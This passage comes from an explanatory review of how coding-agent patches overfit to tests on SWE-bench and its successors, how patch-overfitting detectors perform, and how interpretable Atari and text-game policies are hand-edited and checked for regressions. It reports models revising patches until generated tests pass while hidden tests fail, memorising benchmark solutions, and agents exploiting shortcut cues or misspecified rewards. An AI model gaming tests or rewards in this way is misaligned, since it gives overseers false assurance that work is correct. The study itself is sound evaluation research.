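Ahmed and colleagues then let the model revise the patches that had failed the generated test, showing it the test and the error messages, for up to 15 rounds. The model could also change the test, but it usually changed the patch. Claude and GPT-4o each got 22 more patches to pass, but 14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's failed the hidden tests. Among all passing patches, the share that failed the hidden tests rose to 25.5% for Claude (64 of 251) and 35.9% for GPT-4o (71 of 198).

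With Claude, patches that passed at the first attempt were wrong about a fifth of the time, and patches that the model revised until they passed were wrong nearly two thirds of the time. Revision may not fully explain the difference, because the model only revised patches that had failed at first, and those tasks were probably harder. Some of the generated tests may also have checked for the wrong behavior, and Ahmed and colleagues did not separate bad patches from bad tests. Either way, a pass after several failed attempts deserves less trust than a pass at the first attempt, so an engineer should record the number of attempts.

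Revision still solved a few problems. Eight revised Claude patches passed the hidden tests, seven of which had not passed before. Revision also broke two patches that had been correct, so the net gain was five.

In one Django task, the administration pages displayed structured data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of JSON's double quotes. The generated test checks one small example. The revised patch converts the data to JSON and shows an empty placeholder if the conversion fails. The hidden test includes data that JSON cannot represent and requires Django to display it in the old notation, but the patch shows the placeholder instead.

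A model may overfit even to a test it cannot read. Ahmed and colleagues withheld the generated test and told the model only whether its patch had passed. Fewer patches then passed that test, but the share of them that failed the hidden tests was no lower, at 13 of 18 for Claude and 12 of 17 for GPT-4o. These samples are small, but the result is consistent with what happened to the students in Smith and colleagues' study.

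Even when the models could revise against the benchmark's own test for the issue, the best test available, 13 of 223 passing patches from Claude and 22 of 194 from GPT-4o broke regression tests.

### Right fixes that fail the tests

Stronger tests can also be wrong. Adding tests for the same patches can only reduce the number that pass, so a lower score looks like stricter checking even if the new tests are unfair.

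Yu, Cao and colleagues read their new tests for all 500 tasks and found that the tests for 53 tasks checked for details of the reference patch that the issue did not require. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display a certain kind of data. The developers' fix also shortened the displayed text to 42 characters, and a generated test required that limit, so a patch that fixed the crash but displayed more text would have failed. The researchers corrected these tests before they counted the 2,184 rejected patches. Excluding the 53 tasks altogether lowers the count to 1,683. The true number of wrong patches could be lower still, because the remaining tests also rely on the reference patch to define correct behavior.

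The benchmark's original tests also reject some working solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had this problem, even though OpenAI had screened the tasks for it when creating the benchmark. Those 82 make up about one in six tasks in the whole benchmark. The rate is probably lower among the other tasks, because OpenAI chose the 138 for how often models failed them.

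OpenAI gives two examples. The developers of SymPy had fixed three separate problems in one function in a single change. The task describes only one of the problems, but the tests cover all three, so models often did what the description asked and failed. A test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, stops with an error unless the patch creates a function called "get_annotation", so even a good patch fails if it gives the function a different name.

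OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark is that large models can learn the developers' solutions in training. A model that has memorized the solution could still pass that pylint test, but the tests are no longer held out for that model. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured progress at that level.

Its successor, SWE-bench Pro, has some tests that reject correct solutions and others that let incomplete ones through. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that an automatic check marked 200 of the roughly 730 tasks as broken, and human reviewers marked 249. Yu, Cao and colleagues also tried their method on 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, and in 97 of them it rejected patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. Agents score much lower on SWE-bench Pro than on its predecessor,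 so a benchmark can be hard for agents and still have weak tests.

The equivalent mistake with an edited policy is to judge it by how closely it imitates one approved example. If the reference CoinRun player always jumps over a crate, a test that requires the jump will fail an agent that safely goes around it.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

By the usual standard, a test that a coding agent writes for its own fix must reproduce the bug, which means failing on the faulty program and passing once the reference patch is applied. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked in *SWEPatchTest* whether tests that meet this standard can also be used to judge patches they were not written for.

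They gathered 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for 619 tasks, mostly from SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench. On average, each task had 45 patches that passed the official tests and 89 that failed. Agents wrote new tests for each task, and Lu and colleagues ran these on the faulty program, the reference patch and all the other patches. Four of the twelve agents they evaluated scored as follows:

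| Model writing the tests | Tasks where the tests reproduce the bug | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | Tasks with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The last column is a strict standard, because one wrong verdict among more than a hundred patches fails a task. Lu and colleagues had also removed the tasks that were easy for every agent. The middle columns are more relevant to everyday use. GPT-5.6-sol's tests caught nearly nine in ten wrong patches, but they also rejected half of the right ones.

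The earlier formula assumed that correct patches always pass. If they pass only with probability *a*, the probability that a passing patch is correct becomes

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If half of the patches are right (*p* = 0.5), GPT-5.6-sol's averages (*a* = 0.50 and *f* = 0.11) imply that about 81% of the passing patches are right. That share would be about 90% if the tests accepted every right patch, with *f* unchanged. Rejecting right patches therefore wastes them and also makes a pass weaker evidence that a patch is right.

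The word "right" here means only that a patch passed the official tests. Lu and colleagues excluded tasks whose official tests seemed weak or unfair, but some errors surely remain. One of their examples is Caddy, a web server that failed to start when its configuration listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's tests ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and required an error message when the list was empty, which the official tests do not. The issue mentions neither point. These tests reproduced the bug but accepted only 49.1% of the right patches and rejected only 66.2% of the wrong ones.

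The same can be true of an edited policy. If the old policy fails a test and the new one passes, the test can distinguish those two policies. To find out whether it can also distinguish good edits from bad ones, testers have to try it on several of each.

### Tools that detect overfitting patches

Writing good tests is slow, so researchers have built tools that try to detect overfitting patches without a reference solution. Some look for suspicious patterns in the code, some run the patched program on extra inputs, and others use models trained on past patches.

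The detectors' reported accuracy is high. *ComPass* reports 88% on 2,274 patches from more than 30 repair tools. *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports 80% to 84% for the best detector of each type tested, on a collection of the same size and origin.

Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* that collections pooled from many sources don't contain right and wrong patches in the proportions a developer would meet. They tested six detectors (not including *ComPass*) on patches from tools that had all run under the same conditions. Ten older repair tools produced 819 patches for Java bugs, of which 129 were correct. A detector that labelled every patch as incorrect would be useless, yet it would be 84% accurate on this set. The most accurate of the six detectors,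 LLM4PatchCorrect, was 80% accurate.

No detector was good at both catching overfitting patches and keeping correct ones. LLM4PatchCorrect recognised 87% of the overfitting patches but also discarded more than half of the correct ones. Invalidator, which runs extra tests, kept 92% of the correct patches but let through 65% of the overfitting ones. All the detectors compared were worse at telling correct patches from incorrect ones on a second set, which a language model had written.

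Williams and colleagues then compared the detectors with picking patches at random. For each bug with at least one correct patch, they worked out how many patches a developer would have to draw to have a 95% chance of finding a correct one. They compared this with the number the developer would have to read after a detector had filtered the patches, assuming that the wrong ones came first. Random picking did as well or better for 71% to 96% of the bugs, depending on the detector. (A sixth detector, MIPI, crashed on so many patches that they left it out.)

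Picking patches at random does well partly because most bugs have only a few patches. For more than half of the bugs, reading three randomly chosen patches gave at least an 85% chance of finding a correct one. The comparison also assumes the developer can recognise a correct patch by reading it. An engineer who has changed a neural network's weights usually has only one edited version to judge, and cannot tell whether the edit is right by reading the new weights.

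## Two hand edits to Atari game policies

If a policy is a short program instead of a neural network, an engineer can look for the line that causes a fault and change it. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, did this for two Atari games. In Pong they replaced one variable, and in Seaquest they added one rule. Each edit corrected the behaviour it targeted, but they report no held-out test of either.

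### From a trained network to a program

Their method, INTERPRETER, starts with a neural network that has already learned to play and produces a small program that imitates it. Researchers call this distillation. It has four steps:

1. A tool called OCAtari extracts the positions of objects from the game's memory, so the program can refer to the height of the ball instead of the colours of pixels.
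2. INTERPRETER drops quantities that never change, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles in Pong. It then adds the difference between each pair of remaining quantities, because the gap between paddle and ball is often more useful than either height alone.
3. It collects situations from play, notes which action the network chooses in each, and fits a decision tree to these examples. The tree then plays the game itself. INTERPRETER adds the situations that come up, again with the network's choices, and fits another tree.
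4. After ten trees, it keeps the one with the best score and writes it out in Python as a series of if-else tests.

The tree has to play the game itself because its mistakes lead to situations that a better player never reaches. A tree fitted only to the network's games would have no examples of how to recover.

Distilling a trained network into a tree takes a few minutes. In Pong, a tree of only 16 nodes could outscore its network. Trees of 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games, but no tree matched the network at Tennis or at controlling a simulated walking robot.

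The program copies the network's mistakes along with its skills. Editing the program leaves the network unchanged, so the edit helps only if the program replaces the network.

### How Pong agents came to rely on the wrong paddle

In Pong, the agent moves the right paddle up and down to return a ball. The game controls the left paddle, which follows the ball's height with a small delay. An agent can therefore play well by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

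In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues discovered that agents do this. They built agents called SCoBots, which choose actions in stages that people can inspect. A SCoBot lists the objects on the screen, then computes relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers distil the network into a decision tree.

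When they followed the tree's tests for one moment of a Pong game, they found that the decision to move up depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. To understand how the opponent moves, they then ran a random player for 100,000 frames and compared the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The Pearson correlation was 99.6%, and two rank-based measures gave 99.5% and 96.4%. Kohler and colleagues report 99.9%. The ball also flickers, so the opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable guide.

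Importance maps, a common way of inspecting neural networks, had not revealed the problem. They highlight the parts of the image that most affect a network's decision, but they don't show what the network uses each part for. For Pong, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the policy appeared to play sensibly.

A separate paper, *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), found the same flaw in a network trained on a different implementation of Pong. The network received the heights of both paddles and the ball's position and velocity as numbers, so the flaw doesn't depend on Atari's flickering graphics.

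Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues compare this fault to the CoinRun agent's, but it fits the definition of goal misgeneralization less well. The CoinRun agent skilfully reached the wrong place, whereas the Pong agent may have the right goal, returning the ball, but infer the ball's position from the wrong object. If so, changing which object the agent relies on could be enough to fix the fault.

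### Hiding or freezing the opponent

To confirm the diagnosis, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues used two altered versions of Pong. In NoEnemy, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In LazyEnemy, it stands still after returning the ball and moves again once the agent returns it. In NoEnemy, both ordinary neural networks and SCoBots trained on normal Pong fell to about the level of random play.

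Both versions come from HackAtari, a tool that alters Atari games by overwriting values in their memory while they run. For LazyEnemy, HackAtari resets the opponent's vertical position whenever the ball is heading for the agent, returning it to what it was when the opponent hit the ball.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) measured how freezing the opponent affects a standard neural network. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when either side has 21. The network averaged 16.0 in normal Pong and −12.6 in LazyEnemy, where random play scored −20.1. A few human players, who were poor at Pong, averaged −13.7 in the normal game and −12.2 in LazyEnemy, so freezing the opponent didn't make them worse.

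A network trained on LazyEnemy from the start averaged 18.1 in that version, so the game can be played well with a frozen opponent. But the network may have learned something that works only in LazyEnemy instead of learning to follow the ball, and the researchers give no score for it in normal Pong.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues repaired their own agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it, which took just under six hours. The new agent averaged 17.5 in normal Pong, against 17.2 for the old one, and could also play NoEnemy. The second result was guaranteed once the agent had learned to play normal Pong, because an agent that never receives the opponent's position gets the same information whether or not the opponent is visible.

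They also added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, originally to speed up learning, since a random player needs about 2,230 steps to score its first point. They report that agents trained with this reward didn't rely on the opponent either.

### Replacing Enemy.y with Ball.y

Kohler and colleagues made their repair without retraining. Their Pong program, which scored 15.5 before the edit, fits in a small table. *Player* is the agent's paddle, *Ball* is the ball, and *Enemy* is the opponent's paddle. The variable *x* is the horizontal position, and *y* is the distance from the top of the screen. The numbers are in rescaled units, not pixels.

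| Paddle compared with ball | Where the ball is | Further test | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle well above ball (Player.y − Ball.y ≤ −0.59) | Far left (Ball.x ≤ −0.61) | none | up |
| Paddle well above ball | Anywhere else | Player.y − Ball.y ≤ −0.81 | down |
| Paddle well above ball | Anywhere else | the gap is smaller | stay |
| Any other case | Roughly the left half (Ball.x ≤ 0.05) | **Enemy.y ≤ 0.25** | down |
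| Any other case | Roughly the left half | **Enemy.y > 0.25** | up |
| Any other case | Roughly the right half | Ball.x − Ball.y > −0.20 and Player.y − Ball.y > −0.43 | up |
| Any other case | Roughly the right half | either condition fails | stay |

The program uses the opponent's vertical position in only one test, which applies when the ball is in the left half of the screen and the agent's paddle isn't far above it. The edit replaces Enemy.y with Ball.y in that test and leaves the rest unchanged, including the number 0.25. Kohler and colleagues report that the edited program did as well as before in normal Pong and no longer lost performance in LazyEnemy.

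The table also shows that the faulty test moves the agent's paddle down when the opponent is high and up when the opponent is low, rather than lining the two paddles up. After the edit, the program moves the paddle down when the ball is high and up when it is low. A plausible explanation is that the program positions the paddle while the ball is far away, then uses the tests for the right half of the screen to move it to meet the ball. But the program doesn't show why this works, and someone who expected the edit to make the paddle follow the ball would be wrong about this part of the program.

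INTERPRETER chose the cut-off of 0.25 to suit the opponent's height, so it needn't suit the ball's. Whether it does depends on how the heights were rescaled. One common method measures each quantity from its own average, in units of its own standard deviation. Two quantities rescaled in this way with a correlation of *r* typically differ by

√(2(1 − *r*)).

With *r* = 0.996, that is about 0.09. The two heights would fall on the same side of 0.25 in nearly every situation in normal Pong, so swapping them would make little difference there. A different rescaling method could leave a constant gap between the two heights, and the best cut-off for the ball would then not be 0.25. Kohler and colleagues kept 0.25 and didn't report trying other cut-offs.

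The edited program does well in normal Pong, which serves as a regression test, and a fairly easy one if the two heights almost always agree. LazyEnemy is the test that reveals the fault, and researchers had already used it to expose the same fault in other agents. Kohler and colleagues chose the edit to remove the program's dependence on the opponent, and they report no results for a third version of the game.

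LazyEnemy is also a rather mild test of this program. The opponent freezes only while the ball is travelling towards the agent, and the program's faulty check applies only while the ball is in the left half. The difference between the opponent's height and the ball's therefore matters mainly during the first part of the ball's flight, which starts with the two nearly equal because the opponent has just hit the ball. An opponent that moved independently of the ball would make the heights differ much more.

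A worse edit could also have passed both tests. For example, a rule could use the ball's height when the opponent is standing still and the opponent's height otherwise. This would work in normal Pong, where the opponent follows the ball, and in LazyEnemy, where the opponent is still whenever its height is misleading. It would fail against an opponent that moved up and down at random. A reader could tell this workaround from the real edit by reading the programs, but not from the two test scores.

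### Agents in other altered games

Later work with HackAtari suggests Pong is not unusual. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of trained agent on about 30 altered versions of 17 Atari games. Every kind did substantially worse on the altered games overall.

Most of the changes were meant to make the games easier. An agent that had learned the intended skill should cope with an easier game, whereas an agent may fail at a harder one because of the extra difficulty. To check that the altered games were easier, the researchers had about 130 people practise the original version of one of 15 games and then play both versions. People did better on 13 of the altered games, slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man. The most robust neural network, IMPALA, lost more than half of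 its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the other networks lost more.

These 15 games don't give a fair estimate of how often agents fail, because the researchers picked games on which most agents had already done worse. The results on the larger set are better evidence and less bleak. IMPALA's average there stayed above the level of expert human players even after the changes.

A lower score on an easier game doesn't always mean the agent had learned the wrong thing, either. In one version of Kangaroo, HackAtari removes the monkeys and the falling coconuts, so the mother kangaroo can walk safely to her joey. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues found that a network trained on the original game scored zero in this version, but so did a network trained on the altered game. Without monkeys to punch for points, neither network had the skill to reach a reward, and changing a variable would not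 have given them that skill.

SCoBots lost the least, about 20% overall, which supports the idea that policies built on objects and relations are more robust. Colour changes hardly affected agents of this type, but most changes to how a game worked still hurt them. Dillies, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, explain why a readable policy can still be unsound. If two objects always move together in training, a policy that refers to them by name can pick the wrong one. They propose learning a causal model of the game, so that an agent can tell that the opponent follows the ball and not the other way round.

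The 2025 comparison didn't include the edited Pong program. Blüml and colleagues also warn that once HackAtari is popular, developers may produce agents that overfit to its particular changes. This has already happened with LazyEnemy in Pong, since researchers have both trained and edited agents with it in mind.

### The Seaquest edit

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine with limited oxygen, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers. The manual says to "retrieve as many treasure-divers as you can". The reward is misspecified because, according to Kohler and colleagues, the game gives points for kills but not for saving divers. They report that neither their network nor the program distilled from it brought collected divers to the surface.

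Collecting divers may earn some reward. When Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues gave the submarine unlimited oxygen, agents learned to surface after collecting enough divers, which would be odd if divers were worth nothing. The game may give a bonus for a full load that ordinary agents seldom survive long enough to earn. If so, part of the fault would be that the agents had experienced too little of the game.

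Kohler and colleagues added the rule *if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"* to the top of a 32-node program. The program checks this rule first, so the submarine goes up whenever the condition holds. With the edit, the agent saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%.

They never define *diver_0*. It could be a diver swimming in the sea or the symbol at the bottom of the screen for a diver already on board. The symbol fits better, because the stated purpose was to bring collected divers to the surface. If *diver_0* were a swimming diver, the submarine would head for the surface whenever that diver appeared, often before picking anyone up, which is hard to reconcile with the 98.5% figure. The condition probably checks whether the object is present, since this kind of software often records a missing object's position as zero. But if *x* were rescaled as in Pong, the rule might only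 check whether the object was to the right of its average position.

If *diver_0* does mean a diver on board, the agent goes up as soon as it has one. That suits the measure Kohler and colleagues used but not necessarily the manual's goal. An agent that saves one diver in every game and then dies would score 100% on their measure, while an agent that saves six divers in nine games out of ten, and none in the tenth, would score 90% despite saving more than five times as many. Kohler and colleagues don't report the average number of divers saved, so we can't tell from their result how far the edit advanced the manual's goal.

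They also don't report the game score or how long the submarine survived. Both could have gone down, because the new rule only returns "UP", so the submarine doesn't shoot or steer around anything in its way while the rule is active. Both could also have gone up. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues observed that agents usually shoot at enemies until their oxygen runs out, and the new rule may refill the tank by sending the submarine to the surface, even though none of the tests in the printed program checks oxygen.

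The score was a poor guide to whether the agent pursued the right goal, but it would still have been useful as a regression test. A collapse in the score would have suggested that the agent was saving one diver and then getting killed. The published evidence shows little more than that the rule does what it was written to do in the ordinary game.

Other researchers have corrected faults of this kind by changing the reward and retraining. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues had a language model write a reward for rescuing divers, and agents learned from it. In Kangaroo, punching monkeys earns about 4.5 times as many points as reaching the joey. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues rewarded progress towards the joey, and their agent then completed the level.

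Rewriting a reward can also produce a new fault. In Skiing, the same researchers wanted their agent to pass between pairs of flags, so they added a reward based on its distance from the flags. The agent learned to stop between two flags and stay there. They then added a reward for speed, after which the average score reached −6,530, compared with −23,004 for the unguided agent and −4,336 for a human player. They could only find out what the first reward had taught the agent by training it and watching. By contrast, anyone who knows what *diver_0* means can see from the code how the Seaquest rule affects the submarine's next move.

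### What a reader can establish without testing

Readable edits let a person see the cause of a fault, replace it, and confirm that it has gone. After the Pong edit, the program contains no reference to the opponent, so it is certain to choose the same move in any two situations that differ only in the position of the opponent's paddle. Test games could not prove this for a neural network, however many were played.

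The reader can also see that the Pong edit can only change a move when the ball is in the left half and the agent's paddle isn't far above the ball. In all other situations the program chooses the same move as before, though the edit can change which situations come up later in a game. Retraining a network, by contrast, can alter its behaviour in any situation.

All this raises *p* in the formula for a passing patch, which is the chance that the edit was right before anyone tested it. The diagnosis in Pong was unusually well supported. Researchers had seen the dependence in a decision tree, explained it from the way the opponent moves, and confirmed it by hiding the opponent. The Ball.y edit deserves considerably more confidence than two test results alone would justify. It is still uncertain whether the old cut-off and the policy's other tests, all fitted to games against the usual opponent,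 work when the ball arrives at unfamiliar speeds and angles.

These advantages shrink as programs grow. The Seaquest program is only a few dozen lines long, but several of its tests compare a shark's height with a submarine's horizontal position. Such a test can help the program imitate a network, but it has no meaning that a person could check. Kohler and colleagues could add a rule above this code without understanding it, but they couldn't have found and replaced the cause of an error, as they did in Pong.

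They also asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate Pong policies produced by four methods, and INTERPRETER's program got the best ratings for explainability, interpretability and trust. This is weak evidence that people can repair such programs, because participants were told they didn't have to read the policies carefully, and nobody had to find a fault or make an edit.

### When users edit a partner's policy

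In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) had ordinary users edit a policy and measured the results. The 50 participants played a version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. Each played four rounds with a computer-controlled partner in each of two kitchens.

The researchers divided the participants into five groups of ten. In the first group, the partner's policy was a small decision tree. After each round, participants could add or remove tests in the tree, change what a test checked, and change the actions or their probabilities. The second group had a tree that retrained itself between rounds. The third could look at the tree but not change it, and the fourth had the same tree but never saw it. The fifth group's partner used a neural network.

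In the larger kitchen, where cooperation was optional but led to higher scores, the group that edited the tree improved significantly over the four rounds. Its best scores were also higher than those of the groups with an unchanging tree. In the other kitchen, where a barrier forced the cooks to pass ingredients to each other, editing brought no significant improvement. Scores there fell after the first round before recovering, so some early edits may have done harm. In that kitchen, the neural network did significantly better than all the trees, edited or not.

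Seeing the tree without being able to edit it gave no measurable benefit. The advantage of a readable policy seems to come from what people do with it, which varies from person to person. In the larger kitchen, participants familiar with decision trees improved more. Ratings of the editing tool averaged 58 with a standard deviation of almost 28, so some people found it easy to use and others very hard.

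The experiment is limited evidence about repair. The group of ten people was small, and their partner's fault was poor teamwork, not a clearly identified wrong goal. The trees also played poorly before anyone edited them. In simulated games in the larger kitchen, the tree averaged 171 points and the neural network 295, while two simple hand-written cooks that shared ingredients scored 408. Participants edited a tree after seeing it play in a kitchen and then used it in that same kitchen, so the scores don't measure whether an edit would have helped anywhere else.

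### Rules that can go back into the network

Editing an INTERPRETER program doesn't change the network the program came from. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) presents a network that avoids this limitation. During training, its units learn to behave like the logical operations "and" and "or". The researchers then round each weight to −6, 0 or 6, which lets them translate the network into logical rules. For policies that always choose the same action in the same situation, they can also translate edited rules back into weights.

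Baugh and colleagues tested hand edits to a policy's rules in a small corridor where an agent has to turn right, open three doors and walk to a goal. They then changed how the task ends. In one version the agent had to stop in front of the goal and operate it like a door, and in the other it had to stand on the goal and operate it. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed at both. The researchers edited a few rules for each version, and the edited policies finished in the fewest possible steps without retraining, both as rules and after translation back into a network.

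These edits adapted a working policy to a new task instead of repairing a fault, and the researchers knew exactly what the new task required. The corridor also has one fixed layout, so a single successful run is enough to prove the edit correct if that layout is the only situation that matters. The run doesn't show whether the edit would work in a longer corridor or one with the doors in other places.

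Translating a network into rules can introduce errors before anyone edits the rules. Rounding discards the difference between a strong influence and a weak one, and in one corridor agent it caused the rules to select two actions at once. In Taxi, a game where the agent collects a passenger and drives them to a hotel, the rounded policies got stuck from an average of 3.3 of the 300 possible starting positions. In blackjack, the share of hands won fell from 42.2% to 40.8%. Engineers who edit extracted rules should therefore first compare them with the original network, so that they don't mistake a translation error for an editing error.

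## Rule-based agents repaired behind a regression check

The researchers who edited the Pong and Seaquest agents judged for themselves whether each edit was good enough. A stricter procedure is to specify in advance what an edit must improve and what it must not damage, and to reject any edit that falls short. *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works this way, in which a language model proposes changes to an agent's rules and the system keeps only those that pass an automatic check.

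### How Kintsugi edits its rules

Kintsugi's main test is ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a collection of text games about household chores. A game might ask the player to put a hot cup in a cabinet. The player reads short descriptions and types commands such as "open cabinet 1". Cao and colleagues allow 50 steps per game.

The policy is a file of typed entries, each with a declared type and the form that type requires. Some entries are facts, such as that a microwave heats things. Others are conditions that are true or false at each step, such as whether the agent is holding the object it needs. Rules link conditions to actions. At each step, a simple program goes through the rules in order of priority and follows the first one whose conditions are all true. No language model runs while the agent plays, so a reader can trace every action to particular entries.

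The language model works between games, in a loop:

1. It runs the current rules and reads records of the games, including the failures.
2. It decides which part of the rule base is at fault and proposes an edit.
3. A program checks the edit's form. It rejects a rule that refers to a condition that doesn't exist, for example.
4. The edited agent plays two sets of games. The focused set contains the kind of failure that the edit should fix, and the protected set covers behaviour that already works. If the results are not good enough, the system restores the old rules.

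This resembles generate-and-validate software repair, but uses a diagnosis instead of a blind search. The rule base starts almost empty, so the failures in ALFWorld come from missing rules rather than a wrong goal.

### The acceptance rule and the closed cabinet

Let *K* be the current rule base and *K*′ the edited one. *F* is the share of focused games the agent wins, and *R* is the share of protected games it wins. *H* measures how well the agent plays the focused games apart from winning, for example by making fewer invalid moves, and the developers have to choose this measure beforehand. If *K*′ has the right form, it replaces *K* only when

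*R*(*K*′) ≥ *R*(*K*)

and one of these is also true:

- *F*(*K*′) > *F*(*K*);
- *F*(*K*′) = *F*(*K*) and *H*(*K*′) > *H*(*K*).

Cao and colleagues give the example of an agent that has brought an object to the right cabinet and finds it closed. The agent keeps trying to put the object in, and the command keeps failing. The repair is a rule called OpenGoalRecep (short for "open goal receptacle"), which opens the container when four conditions are true:

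- the task involves putting an object somewhere;
- the agent is holding that object and is ready to put it down;
- the agent is at the right container;
- the container can be opened and is closed.

Once the cabinet is open, the last condition is false, so the new rule no longer applies. The existing rule for putting things down then works.

Suppose the focused set has 10 games with closed containers, all lost so far, and the protected set has 20 games with open containers or plain surfaces, all won. Adding OpenGoalRecep raises *F* from 0 to 1 and leaves *R* at 1, so the system keeps the rule. A cruder rule that always tries to open the container could also raise *F* to 1. But if it made the agent lose two games by trying to open a countertop, *R* would fall to 0.9 and the system would reject it.

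### Plausible edits that the check rejected

Cao and colleagues list the cruder rule among the plausible edits that Kintsugi did not accept, because it can waste steps or produce invalid commands. Another was a general procedure for cleaning, heating and cooling, which seemed to make progress but could fail to take the object back out or break tasks the agent could already do. A rule that applied whenever the agent held an object interfered with tasks involving two objects or a lamp. Each of these edits responds to a real failure but also applies in situations where its action is wrong.

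The check also rejected edits for a simulated robot arm. In one task, the arm must fit a square nut and a round nut onto pegs. A rule to start with the square nut made the arm succeed from one starting arrangement but fail from another that had worked before. The accepted edit chooses the order according to the scene. With it, the arm succeeded from all five starts in one set and from four of five in another, as before.

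In a tool-hanging task, some edits moved a frame closer to its base, but the arm never completed the task. Kintsugi rejected these edits, and the final success rate was 0 out of 5. The formula allows an edit that improves *H* without winning more games, so either closeness did not count towards *H* here or the check was stricter than the formula.

It is unclear how much the check contributed in ALFWorld. Cao and colleagues give a full count of accepted and rejected edits for only one ALFWorld run, in which GPT-4o proposed ten edits and the check accepted them all. The agent won no games until the tenth edit, after which it won all 134. The first nine edits passed because they filled gaps in the rule base that the check had listed. GPT-4o also needed an explicit description of the kinds of plan the system could use. Without it, the model kept proposing malformed or overly narrow rules and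 never succeeded.

The formula counts only wins in the protected games, so an edit that wastes steps there can pass if the agent still finishes in time. Because *R* is an average, an edit can also break one protected game, fix another and leave *R* unchanged. This can't happen if the agent won every protected game before the edit, but it could happen with the nuts, where the earlier result was four out of five.

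An edit can raise an agent's average score while breaking problems the agent had already solved. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied agents that improve by editing their own written instructions. Such agents usually keep any edit that raises the average score. Across five benchmarks, accepted edits broke between 2.5% (ALFWorld) and 42.8% (OfficeQA) of the problems already solved.

Their alternative runs the old and new instructions on the same problems and counts how many the edit fixes and how many it breaks. In the simplest version, it then calculates the chance of at least that many gains if each changed problem were equally likely to be a gain or a loss. That chance is 36% for five gains and three losses, which is weak evidence for the edit, but only 0.4% for eight gains and no losses. With this check, accepted edits broke a smaller share of solved problems in 19 of 20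 combinations of benchmark and language model and an equal share in the other, and final scores were higher in all 20.

### Did the test games guide the edits?

In Kintsugi's main ALFWorld run, GPT-5.5 proposed the edits. Three rounds added 13 rules and took the agent from winning no games to winning all of them.

| Round | Rules added | Tasks targeted | Targeted games won, before and after | Total won |
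|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Put one or two objects somewhere | 0/41, then 41/41 | 41/134 |
| 2 | 2 | Examine an object under a lamp | 0/18, then 18/18 | 59/134 |
| 3 | 3 | Clean, heat or cool an object and put it somewhere | 0/75, then 75/75 | 134/134 |

After each round, the agent still won every game it had won before, though it had won none before the first round. The results are for whole rounds, so they don't show the effect of OpenGoalRecep alone.

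The targeted games add up to 134, which is also the size of the final test set. ALFWorld has 3,553 training games and a separate set of 134 games in rooms that don't appear in training. Shridhar and colleagues' counts for each kind of task in that set match the 41, 18 and 75 targeted games exactly. The three rounds of repair therefore covered the whole test set.

In the GPT-4o run, the test games certainly guided the edits. Cao and colleagues write that every check used all 134 games, and their total of 1,474 games equals 11 runs of 134, one before any edits and one after each of the ten edits. In the main run, GPT-5.5 very probably learned from the same 134 games. They don't say outright which games it used, but they mention no separate games for editing and report each round's repairs on the test games.

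If so, the 100% score is not a held-out result. It shows that the edits are plausible patches, since a loop that keeps editing until the agent wins every game will reach 100% whenever it succeeds. Cao and colleagues say the score should not be read as "open-ended generalization". If GPT-5.5 instead learned only from other games, and the test scores did not influence its edits, the result would show that the rules work in new rooms, but only for the six kinds of task they were written for.

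Cao and colleagues also report a score of 100% in each of five repeated runs. Each run used the same rules on the same games, so this shows only that the result is repeatable.

Even so, the rules probably work in other rooms. Thirteen rules are too few to store the solutions to 134 games, and OpenGoalRecep doesn't mention any particular object or cabinet. The rule base also contains hints about where objects are usually found, but the agent still won all 48 games in a smaller test without them. The finished rules could be tested on some of the thousands of training games, as long as those games had not guided the edits. This would take little compute because the agent plays without a language model.

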